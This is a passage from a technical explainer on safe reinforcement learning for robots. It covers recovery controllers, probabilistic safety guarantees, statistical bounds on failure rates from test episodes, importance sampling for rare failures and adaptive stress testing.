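Here θ is the policy network's weights, and p_t is the probability density that the policy gives to the action taken at step t. m_t is 1 if the robot is inside the safe region at that step and 0 otherwise. G is the return of the whole episode, including the parts under the recovery controller, and J is the average return of the two controllers working together. The recovery controller doesn't depend on θ, so its actions don't contribute to the derivative. An off-policy critic doesn't need this correction, because it can learn from any controller's actions.

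SafeExplorer also trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only when the recovery succeeds. This filter was essential on the four-legged Ant, whose recovery controller succeeded in only 70% to 91% of cases. All ten seeds reached the return threshold of 2,250 with the filter, while at most two did in any version without it.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives average falls over all of training. The last row is calculated from the reductions they report when they include the falls from training the recovery controller.

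| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lag | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, with recovery training | about 180 | about 19,000 | about 6,200 |

SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO on the three robots. These ratios assume that a recovery controller is already available. Including the falls from training it reduces the ratios to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8, though reusing the controller would spread those extra falls over several training runs.

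PPO is also a weak baseline because it has no separate fall constraint. CPO and PPO-Lag, which had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, and CPO also did so on Ant. Neither needed a recovery controller. SafeExplorer's advantage on those two robots is its higher reward, which on Ant was 2,698 against 1,153 for CPO and 1,530 for PPO-Lag. On Go1 it also clearly had fewer falls, even counting those during recovery training.

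A bad recovery controller can be worse than none. On a two-legged walker, poor controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and kept the walker from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often the controller succeeds before using it in training.

### A guarantee that covers learning

SafeExplorer makes falls rarer without guaranteeing a limit on them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a limit on expected cost that applies to every policy the robot runs while learning, as well as to the finished one. Its method, SBSRL, learns a model of how the robot moves. Because many models fit the data so far, it draws M possible models at random and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is low enough under all of them:

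$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\qquad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M$$

J_c(π, f) is the expected total cost of an episode when the robot follows policy π and moves according to model f. The margin Δ_ζ allows for the difference between the true dynamics, f*, and the closest sampled model. SBSRL considers the accepted policies that would provide enough new information about the robot and runs the one with the highest predicted reward. Exploration ends when no accepted policy is informative enough.

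The theorem states that

$$P\big(J_c(\pi_n,f^\star)\le d\ \text{ for every episode } n\big)\ge 1-2\delta$$

where π_n is the policy in episode n and the designer chooses δ. With δ = 0.025, there is at least a 95% chance that every policy in the training run meets the limit. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The random disturbances at each step are independent and follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance.
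- The true dynamics differ from a known starting model by a function whose size and roughness, measured by a suitable norm, stay below a known bound B.
- At least one policy satisfies the cost limit, with some room to spare, under every model that the starting knowledge allows.

The last two assumptions require knowledge of the robot before learning begins. Without it, no initial policy could be known to be safe.

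The theorem limits expected constraint cost, not the cost of each episode. With d = 25, it would allow policy B, which incurs a cost of 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes and none in the rest. A robot that runs 100 episodes with policies like B has a 92% chance of at least one disastrous episode, even though the guarantee holds.

The number of models needed, M, can also be large. It has to satisfy (1 − p)^M ≤ δ, where p is the probability that one random model is close enough to the truth. The experiments used 30 models, but for a system with four state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula requires more than 8,900, however loosely one defines "close enough".

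In simulation, SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart without exceeding its cost limit in any of five runs per task. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. These experiments used a faster sampling method that the theorem doesn't cover, and they penalised predicted violations instead of forbidding them. A variant with sampling closer to the theory also had no violations.

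SBSRL also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, with the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the constraint cost. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy while staying within the limit. This version used neural networks instead of the Gaussian process models in the proof, so the evidence for its safety is experimental and the proof's guarantee does not apply. It also started from a dataset of real driving. Any collisions while collecting that data count towards the total violations, as do falls while training a recovery controller.

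## Estimating the probability of safety from test episodes

After training, a tester can freeze the policy and run it as often as time allows. With enough runs, the tester can support a statement such as "with 95% confidence, this policy fails in fewer than 1% of episodes". The tester only needs to run the policy and observe the results, whereas a bound from a barrier function requires knowledge of how the robot moves.

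### Counting failures

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy, including any running averages that it uses to rescale its observations.
2. Define failure. An episode might fail if it has any cost, if its cost exceeds 25, or if the robot doesn't finish its task.
3. Choose the number of test episodes, N, and the confidence level.
4. Run N new episodes, each from a freshly drawn starting state, and count the failures, k.
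5. Report k, N and an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Let p be the policy's true probability of failing in an episode. If the episodes are independent and p is the same for all of them, the number of failures K follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

Test episodes are not independent if the simulator carries state over from one episode to the next. Two episodes that use the same random seed are also not independent, because one may be a copy of the other.

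The observed failure rate, k/N, can easily be lower than p by luck. The *Clopper–Pearson* upper bound allows for this. It is the value p_max at which a result of k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}p_{\max}^{\,j}(1-p_{\max})^{N-j}=\delta$$

If the true p were higher than p_max, a test would produce k or fewer failures with probability less than δ. The bound therefore falls below the true p in at most a fraction δ of tests, whatever p and N are, so its confidence level is 1 − δ. Most statistics software can compute p_max as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

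A claim such as "below 5% at 90% confidence" contains two unrelated numbers. The 5% is the failure rate the user will tolerate, and the 90% means that the test may give a wrong bound up to 10% of the time.

Many textbooks use a normal approximation instead, with p̂ = k/N:

$$\hat p+z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$$

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. This formula fails when failures are rare. With k = 0 it gives a bound of 0 for any N, so a single clean episode would "prove" that the policy never fails. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of getting through 100 episodes without a failure, so the supposed 95% bound would be wrong 37% of the time. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, choose the Clopper–Pearson bound for this reason.

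### When every episode is clean

With no failures, the sum above has only one term, so

$$(1-p_{\max})^N=\delta\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p_{\max}=1-\delta^{1/N}$$

Solving for N gives the number of clean episodes needed for each claim:

| Failure rate below | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

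If N test episodes contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra episodes, but demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many. This makes it impractical to rule out very rare failures by random testing alone.

A test is still useful if one episode fails. One failure in 299 episodes raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability from 1.0% to 1.6%. A test of 473 episodes with one failure would give a bound of 1%.

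Planning for some failures is often wiser than hoping for none. Policy B, the HalfCheetah that speeds in 2.5% of episodes, easily satisfies a requirement of 5%. Yet it has only a 32% chance of completing 45 episodes without a failure, so the shortest test would usually reject it. GS and colleagues calculate how many episodes are needed to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence when some episodes fail:

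| Failures | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

If the tester decides in advance to run 306 episodes and accept up to 10 failures, Policy B passes about 85% of the time. A policy whose true failure rate is 4.5% would need a much longer test.

### Five safe policies and the sixth

Suppose a researcher trains SAC-Lag with five seeds and tests each policy on 1,000 episodes, and all 5,000 episodes are clean. Three different 95% bounds follow from this result:

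| Question | Sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| How often does one particular policy fail? | 1,000 episodes | 0.3% |
| How often does a policy picked at random from the five fail? | 5,000 episodes | 0.06% |
| How likely is a new seed to produce a policy that fails the same test? | 5 policies | 45% |

The last bound applies the zero-failure formula to policies instead of episodes, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%. With ten clean policies out of ten it is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 clean policies out of 59. More episodes with the original five policies wouldn't lower it. Five good seeds can't rule out that nearly half of all seeds go wrong, but the 45% isn't an estimate of how many do.

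Pooling episodes from several seeds hides this distinction and can also hide a bad policy. If one of the five policies fails in 5% of its episodes and the others never fail, the pooled failure rate is 1% and its 95% upper bound is about 1.3%. A user who receives the bad policy gets a failure rate about four times that bound. Listing the failures and episodes separately for each policy avoids the problem and requires no extra test episodes.

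### An acceptance test for twelve policies

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for buyers of control software. A telecommunications company, for example, might receive a policy for adjusting its antennas from a vendor that won't reveal how the policy works or was trained. The company can only send observations to the policy and see which actions it returns.

GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the policy doesn't complete its task or if the cost exceeds a budget d. The task condition matters because a robot that falls over immediately has little time to incur cost. On the speed-limited Ant, one PPO policy exceeded the cost budget in 97.5% of normal episodes. When they added random noise to its sensor readings, the policy never exceeded the budget, but it failed its task in 86% of episodes. If only cost counted, the noise would appear to have made the robot perfectly safe.

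GS and colleagues trained PPO, TRPO and their Lagrangian versions on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using 10 million steps and one training seed per policy. All four methods are on-policy, so the experiment has no off-policy baseline. The team ran 10,000 test episodes per policy in each test condition, with d = 100, and passed a policy if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. For the main noise tests, which cover nine combinations of sensor and motor noise, they wanted 90% confidence that all nine bounds held at once, so they divided the permitted error by nine. Each bound therefore uses δ = 0.1/9, or about 1.1%.

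The results without noise were as follows:

| Task | Policy | Task failed | Cost above 100 | Either | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Ant Velocity | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Ant Velocity | PPO-Lag | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| Ant Velocity | TRPO-Lag | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Car Goal | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
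| Car Goal | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| Car Goal | PPO-Lag | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| Car Goal | TRPO-Lag | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Point Goal | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| Point Goal | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Point Goal | PPO-Lag | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| Point Goal | TRPO-Lag | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Only two of the twelve policies pass, both trained with TRPO-Lag. The TRPO-Lag policy for Car Goal narrowly misses, with an observed failure rate of 4.6% and an upper bound of 5.1%. Its true failure rate may still be below 5%, but the test did not establish this. Without the correction for nine conditions, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

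When a policy's failure rate is this close to the threshold, whether it passes depends partly on chance. The same policy passed when GS and colleagues added 5% Gaussian noise to its motor commands, with an observed failure rate of 4.4%. Two further runs of 10,000 episodes under normal conditions gave 4.6% and 4.8%, so this result isn't evidence that noise makes the car safer. The policy also passed seven of nine tests with delayed motor commands, although the paper's text describes it as unreliable under delay.

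Larger changes had much clearer effects. With 5% Gaussian noise on the sensors, the failure rate of the TRPO-Lag policy rose from 0.8% to 92% on Ant Velocity and from 2.9% to 39% on Point Goal. A bound calculated from test episodes therefore applies only to the conditions of those episodes.

The budget of 100 is the weakest part of the experiment. The Lagrangian policies trained with a limit of 25, and all three TRPO-Lag policies had average costs between 28 and 30 in the tests without noise. Even the two that passed therefore missed their training limit. On Ant Velocity, no episode of the TRPO-Lag policy cost more than 100, but the average was 29.7. An average that high is possible only if at least 6.2% of the episodes cost more than 25:

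$$100q+25(1-q)\ge 29.7\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q\ge 0.062$$

With a budget of 25, the same policy would have failed the 5% requirement. GS and colleagues also varied the budget in tests with small bounded disturbances. For the TRPO-Lag policy on Ant Velocity, the upper bound, averaged over nine conditions, was 3% for a budget of 100, 38% for 50 and 80% for 25.

Each policy was trained with only one seed, so the table ranks twelve individual policies and gives almost no evidence about the methods. PPO-Lag's poor result on Ant Velocity could easily come from one bad run.

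### Over budget in a quarter of episodes

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) tested several seeds per method in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and never practises on the robot. Its method scores each episode by how safe it looks, keeps the safest and trains a policy to imitate them.

The method's certificate covers the training data. Haroon and Fleming label 200 randomly chosen recordings as within or over the cost budget and, if the labels pass a statistical test, can state with 90% confidence that at most 25% of the selected recordings are over budget. The resulting policy can still be unsafe: on the speed-limited Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were over budget, but the policies had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20.

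They therefore also counted failures in test episodes of the trained policies. The experiment covered 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds per task and 100 episodes per policy. An episode failed if its cost exceeded the budget, which was 20 for speed tasks and 25 for navigation. At 90% confidence, with the episodes pooled across all tasks, the upper bounds on the failure rate were:

| Training data for the imitating policy | Upper bound |
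|---|---|
| All recorded episodes (one seed per task) | 62.7% |
| Recordings selected by their method | 22.4% |
| Only recordings known to be within budget | 24.3% |

The last row shows a *full-label oracle*, which is given labels showing whether each recorded episode stayed within budget and discards those that did not. Its policies still exceed the budget in about a quarter of episodes, but by the usual standard of average cost, it is safe on 12 of the 15 tasks. On Point Goal at Level 2, for example, its average cost of 21.4 is within the budget of 25, while the upper bound on its failure rate is 35%.

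Haroon and Fleming note that bounds pooled over seeds apply to a policy chosen at random from the five. On Ant Velocity, their method's pooled bound on the probability of exceeding the cost budget is 0.5%, which is possible only if all 500 test episodes stayed within budget. Each policy had only 100 of those episodes, so the bound for any one policy is 2.3%. The bound on the probability that a policy trained with a sixth seed would fail the same test is 37%. All three bounds are at 90% confidence.

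Pooling can hide differences between policies. On Point Circle at Level 1, the pooled bound is 28.9%, but in longer tests three policies had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1. Haroon and Fleming checked whether the selected training data could have been used to identify bad policies in advance. Across all tasks, each property they examined, such as the size of the data or the share of over-budget recordings, explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost between seeds, so the tester has to run each policy to find the bad ones.

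### Why mean cost needs more episodes

Researchers who use the standard cost limit of 25 may want a bound on average cost instead of the failure rate. This takes many more episodes, because a rare failure can have a very high cost. Suppose a HalfCheetah policy has zero cost in all of 100 test episodes. At 95% confidence, its probability of incurring any cost in an episode could still be 2.95%. If each episode with a failure had a cost of 1,000, the average cost would be 29.5, so the test can't show that the average is below the limit.

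Hoeffding's inequality gives a general upper bound on the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le \bar C+R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here C̄ is the average cost in the test and R is the largest cost possible in an episode. With R = 1,000 and 10,000 episodes, the second term adds 15 to every average cost in CORE-RL. The TRPO-Lag policy on Ant Velocity has an average cost of 29.7, so its bound is 44.7. For the same policy and episodes, the bound on the failure rate is only 0.2 percentage points above the observed rate. Reducing the added 15 to 1.5 would take a million episodes.

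Haroon and Fleming used an empirical Bernstein bound, which is tighter when costs vary little:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le \bar C+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}$$

V is the variance of the observed costs. For R = 1,000 and 90% confidence, the last term is 71 with 100 episodes and 3.5 with 2,000. A test of 100 episodes could therefore never show by this method that the average cost is below 25, even if every observed cost were zero, so each policy was run for 2,000 new episodes.

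With the longer tests, all five seeds had bounds within the budget on 10 of the 15 tasks. On Car Button at Level 2, the average cost was 18.4, below the budget of 25, but the worst policy's bound was 26.1. The same 12 tasks had average costs within the budget after 100 episodes and after 2,000, but the longer tests added a guarantee for most of them. The guarantee applies to each policy separately, and Haroon and Fleming don't claim that all 75 bounds hold at once.

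### How a bound becomes invalid

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes that the tester chose the policy and the number of episodes before seeing the results. Several common habits violate this.

One mistake is to calculate a checkpoint's bound from the same episodes that the tester used to choose it. As with average scores, the tester can avoid this by testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes.

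Testing many policies or conditions also weakens the guarantee, because each test is another chance of a false pass. A *Bonferroni correction* fixes this by dividing δ by the number of tests, as GS and colleagues did for their nine noise conditions. With 20 candidates and an overall confidence of 90%, each test uses δ = 0.005. The number of clean episodes a candidate needs to show a failure rate below 5% then rises only from 45 to 104.

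When the candidates have a natural order, such as from most to least cautious, *fixed-sequence testing* can be more efficient. The tester sets the order in advance, tests each candidate at the full δ and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. A false pass can happen only if the first unsafe candidate in the sequence passes its test, which has probability at most δ. Haroon and Fleming compared fixed-sequence testing with Bonferroni for choosing how much training data to keep, using 12 candidate thresholds. On Point Goal at Level 1, fixed-sequence testing produced a certificate in 65% of simulated trials and Bonferroni in 30%.

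Stopping when the results look good is harder to spot in a published paper. GS and colleagues suggest saving time by adding episodes only while a pass still seems feasible. But their table of required episodes assumes a fixed N, so using it as a stopping rule increases the error rate. For example, a tester might stop and pass a policy after 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with at most one, 105 with at most two or 132 with at most three. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of episodes has about a 10% chance of passing each test on its own, but a 20% chance of passing at least one. A tester who wants four chances to stop can divide δ by four, which raises the first threshold from 45 clean episodes to 72.

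Publishing only the successful tests is misleading even when each test is valid. Haroon and Fleming repeated their test of the training data thousands of times with different random samples of 200 labels. On Point Goal at Level 2, the selected data passed about 5% of the time, and every pass was wrong because the data always exceeded the 25% limit. The guarantee still held, since it allows false passes in up to 10% of all tests, but publishing only the passes would have meant publishing only errors. Researchers who report a certified policy should therefore also state how many other policies they tested.

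### A test planned in advance

In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) avoided these mistakes in a test on Point Goal at Level 2. They trained three PPO-Lag policies and ran each with two ways of adding random noise to its actions.

In an earlier test, they counted an episode as a success if the robot reached a goal before incurring any cost. They report that this test didn't establish a success probability above 50%. After a small pilot with 16 seeds, they settled on a new definition, in which the robot must avoid all cost until it reaches its first goal or 500 steps have passed. Before the final test, they fixed this definition and a list of 256 *reset seeds*, the random numbers that set each episode's starting layout. They also checked that none of these seeds had appeared in the earlier test or in development.

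Because the 256 layouts are fixed and some are harder than others, the probability of success isn't the same in every episode, as the binomial model requires. Khilji and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality instead, which needs only independence. They allowed a total error of 0.1% and divided it among the six combinations. If S episodes succeed, the lower bound on the average probability of success is

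$$p_L=\frac{S}{256}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/0.001)}{2\times 256}}$$

The second term is 0.13. The best combination succeeded in 211 episodes, or 82%, which gives a lower bound of 69%. The worst succeeded in 187, or 73%, which gives a lower bound of 60%.

The new definition is easier to satisfy than the old one because a robot that stands still in a safe place for 500 steps counts as a success. Only 59 to 107 episodes per combination reached a goal, and in four of the six combinations most successful episodes ran out of time. Khilji and colleagues state that the result doesn't certify task completion.

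The bounds also apply only to the average over these 256 layouts. A tester who draws layouts at random can extend the claim to all layouts the simulator generates, but neither design provides much information about new training runs. With all three policies passing, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a fourth seed would fail is 63%.

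## Rare failures and changed conditions

Ordinary test episodes provide little information about failures so rare that the test contains almost none, or about conditions the test left out. Testers can partly solve the problem of rare failures by running the dangerous cases more often. Changed conditions are harder to evaluate, because no calculation on the old episodes can replace episodes from the new conditions.

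### How many episodes a rare failure needs

Suppose a policy fails with probability p, and a tester counts k failures in N independent episodes. The estimate k/N has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

If a tester runs N independent episodes and each fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np. When p is small, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(Np), so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester therefore needs about 10 million episodes.

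Ten million episodes of 1,000 steps each add up to 10 billion steps. Running them takes just under three hours at a million steps per second, the speed of CRAX's fastest tasks, and almost six days at 20,000 steps per second. A physical robot that takes 20 steps per second would need about 16 years.

Rare failures also slow training. As a policy improves, the same number of randomly chosen episodes contains fewer failures, so the policy has fewer mistakes to learn from (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*).

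### Testing the dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in normal use, then corrects for the difference. Suppose a drone meets a strong gust in one flight out of 1,000, crashes in 1% of those flights, and otherwise never crashes. Its crash rate in normal use is 1 in 100,000.

The tester first chooses a *proposal distribution*, q, which sets how often each condition occurs in the test. Here, half the test flights have a strong gust. Each condition x then gets a weight, w(x) = P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is its probability in normal use:

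| Condition | Normal use | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong gust | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Calm air | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 |

The tester runs N flights, adds up the weights of those that crashed and divides by N:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(x_i)\,f(x_i)$$

Here f is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. In 20,000 flights, about 10,000 have a gust and 100 of those crash, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, or 1 in 100,000. The method is correct on average because q cancels out when a condition that occurs too often by some factor has its weight divided by the same factor. The relative error is about 10%, and simple counting would need 10 million flights to match that.

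### A confident wrong answer

The drone example works because the tester knows what causes crashes. Suppose the drone also has a sensor fault that occurs in one flight out of 20,000, whatever the weather, and always causes a crash. The true crash rate is then about 6 in 100,000.

If the tester doesn't know about the fault and runs the same test, the fault has a 61% chance of never striking in the 10,000 calm flights. A fault during a gusty flight has a weight of only 0.002, so it hardly changes the estimate. The tester would then report a crash rate of about 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10%, when the true rate is six times as high. If the fault does strike once in calm air, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to 11 in 100,000. The average over many such tests is correct, but most single tests give an estimate that is far too low, with no sign that anything is wrong. If every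 test flight had a gust, even an unlimited number of flights would miss the calm-air faults.

The same error can occur when a program searches for a good proposal automatically. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a two-dimensional test problem with three failure regions. A method whose proposal rarely sampled extreme values missed the third, which clearly biased its estimate. The paper's remedy is a proposal that samples extreme values more often.

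Long episodes cause a different problem. If the tester changes the probability of a disturbance at every step, an episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights, and He and colleagues warn that such products can become very large. Suppose each step's weight is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. After 1,000 steps the average weight is still 1, but a typical episode has a weight of about 0.007. A few episodes with enormous weights keep the average at 1, and if the test includes none of them, its estimate will usually be too low.

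### A bound for weighted failures

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that every failure counts equally, so it doesn't apply to weighted failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that does. The method takes a set of starting states that a simplified model predicts to be safe, then uses a more realistic simulator to bound the probability of failure from that set. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* summarises the method as "find, target, certify".

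To find the failures, the program runs episodes from various starting states and fits a statistical model that predicts which others will fail. It then targets the predicted failure region with a *defensive mixture*. A fraction α of test episodes start in that region, and the rest start as they would in normal use. The ordinary episodes keep every weight at or below W = 1/(1 − α). If Z̄ is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results, then with confidence 1 − β,

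$$p\le\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

This is the empirical Bernstein bound for mean cost, with the largest possible weight in place of the largest possible cost.

The last term covers failures with large weights that the test missed. For the drone's 20,000 test flights, W is about 2 and the 95% upper bound is about 87 in 100,000. This is safely above the true crash rate even with the hidden sensor fault, but it is 87 times the estimate. If 20,000 ordinary flights had no crashes, simple counting would give a smaller upper bound of 15 in 100,000. Importance sampling can give a much better estimate of a rare failure rate without giving a better guarantee. Its advantage grows as the test gets longer, because the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the margin in simple counting shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

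Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on two controllers. The first had to brake a car behind another car, and its true failure rate was 0.845%. The weighted bound approached this value much faster than simple counting did. The second had to keep a quadrotor within a range of heights, and its true failure rate was about 1.37%. With a million episodes and β set to one in a million, the weighted bound was 1.38% and counting gave 1.43%. Counting would need more than ten million episodes to get as close as the weighted bound.

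Both failure rates are around 1%, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for failures that occur once in 100,000 episodes. The predicted failure region for the quadrotor missed some failures. The ordinary episodes in the mixture keep the bound valid anyway, but each failure sampled outside the region has a large weight and makes the bound looser.

### Searching for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system can fail. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes this goal from finding any failure at all and from estimating how often failures occur.

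The search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which a second agent controls the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it, the simulator carries out the chosen disturbance, lets the system respond, and returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure occurred. The agent earns more reward for likely disturbances and for causing a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal as

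$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t}\;P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\in E$$

where the actions a are disturbances and E is the set of failure states.

The likelihood of a failure matters because some failure is nearly always possible. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. They used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. A similar search could show where a new policy is less safe than SAC-Lag, even if the new policy's average cost is lower.

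The search doesn't show how often a policy fails. Suppose policy C has one way to fail, with a probability of 1 in a million, and policy D has 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Policy C has the most likely single failure, but policy D fails 100 times as often. The share of searches that end in failure isn't a failure rate, because the agent chose the disturbances to cause failures. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) caution in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that speeding up the search for failures can make probabilities misleading.

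A policy may be unsafe even if a search finds no failures, and a search may find the same failure many times. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original form of adaptive stress testing tends to find similar failures repeatedly and to find unavoidable crashes. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a wider range of failures. A tester can use these failures to help choose a proposal distribution for importance sampling, which then estimates the probability of failure.

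### What a bound covers

A bound from test episodes applies to the mix of starting states, disturbances and dynamics that produced those episodes. (The dynamics are the rules for how the robot moves, including friction and motor strength.) If a share s of episodes in real use are of a kind that the test never included, the failure rate can be as high as

$$(1-s)\,p+s$$

With p = 1% and s = 5%, this is about 6%.

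The test results apply to new hazard layouts from the same random generator as the test layouts, but not to denser ones. A change in friction affects every episode, so s is 1 and the formula gives no useful limit. A HalfCheetah trained to run just below its speed limit might exceed it constantly on a surface with better grip. Changing the sensors alters what the policy observes, and in the CORE-RL tests, adding only sensor noise caused a policy that had passed to fail most of its episodes. Moving to a physical robot can change the hazard layout, friction and sensors all at once.

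A test that seems to use new conditions may repeat those used in training. Tetteh and Fleming trained their driving policies on a pool of 10,000 scenarios in the simulator MetaDrive, numbered from 0 to 9,999. They specified scenarios 10,000 to 10,049 for testing, but the test program divides each number by 10,000 and uses the remainder, so it ran scenarios 0 to 49 from the training pool. They acknowledge this and describe their results as in-distribution.

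The scenarios used in each training run were not recorded. A run had at least 1,000 episodes, so if it drew scenarios uniformly at random, each test scenario had at least a 9.5% chance of appearing in training. The results can still be used to compare two methods on familiar kinds of road, but not to judge how either copes with unfamiliar ones. Testing on a separate pool of scenarios from the same generator would show whether the policies had memorised their training roads. Testing a change in conditions would require something like heavier traffic or different friction.

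### Two levels of chance

A policy may have to work in many environments, such as warehouses with different floors. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, call each environment a task and bound the share of new tasks on which a policy performs well enough. The tester sees only some tasks, and only some episodes in each, so the bound has to allow for the chance that either sample is unrepresentative.

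The tester draws n tasks at random and runs m episodes in each. For each task, the tester calculates a lower bound on average performance, such as the probability of success, that is wrong with probability at most β. Let k be the number of tasks whose lower bound is below the required performance, B. The bound also allows for a few of the other n − k lower bounds to be wrong, by requiring only K of them to be correct. With confidence 1 − δ, the policy then reaches B on at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks, where ε solves

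$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-K}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}=P(\text{at least }K\text{ correct})-\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{n+1}\Big)$$

The probability on the right is binomial, with n − k bounds that are each correct with probability 1 − β. A program can try every K and keep the smallest ε, because dividing δ by n + 1 already accounts for this choice.

Suppose a policy succeeds in all 1,000 episodes on each of 200 tasks. With Schnitzer and colleagues' settings of β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound on each task's success probability is 99.1% and ε is about 7%. The tester can be 99% confident that the policy will succeed at least 99% of the time on about 93% of new tasks. If the tester knew the success probabilities exactly, the 93% would rise to 97.7%.

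Episodes from the same task aren't independent draws from the range of tasks, so pooling all 200,000 episodes would give a misleadingly low bound on the probability of failure. One episode from each task is enough to estimate whether the next episode on a new task will succeed. With 200 successes out of 200, the probability of failure is below 2.3% at 99% confidence. The extra episodes help to estimate how reliable the policy will be when it stays in one new environment.

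Schnitzer and colleagues tested the bound on a grid world, two simulated running robots and a navigation task, using up to 200 tasks and 1,000 episodes per task. The bounds held every time and were close to the values measured over 10 million episodes per environment. The running robots varied in mass and size, and the policies received both as inputs, which makes adapting easier than it would be without them. The guarantee also requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave transfer from simulation to a real robot to future work.

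### From a simulator to a robot

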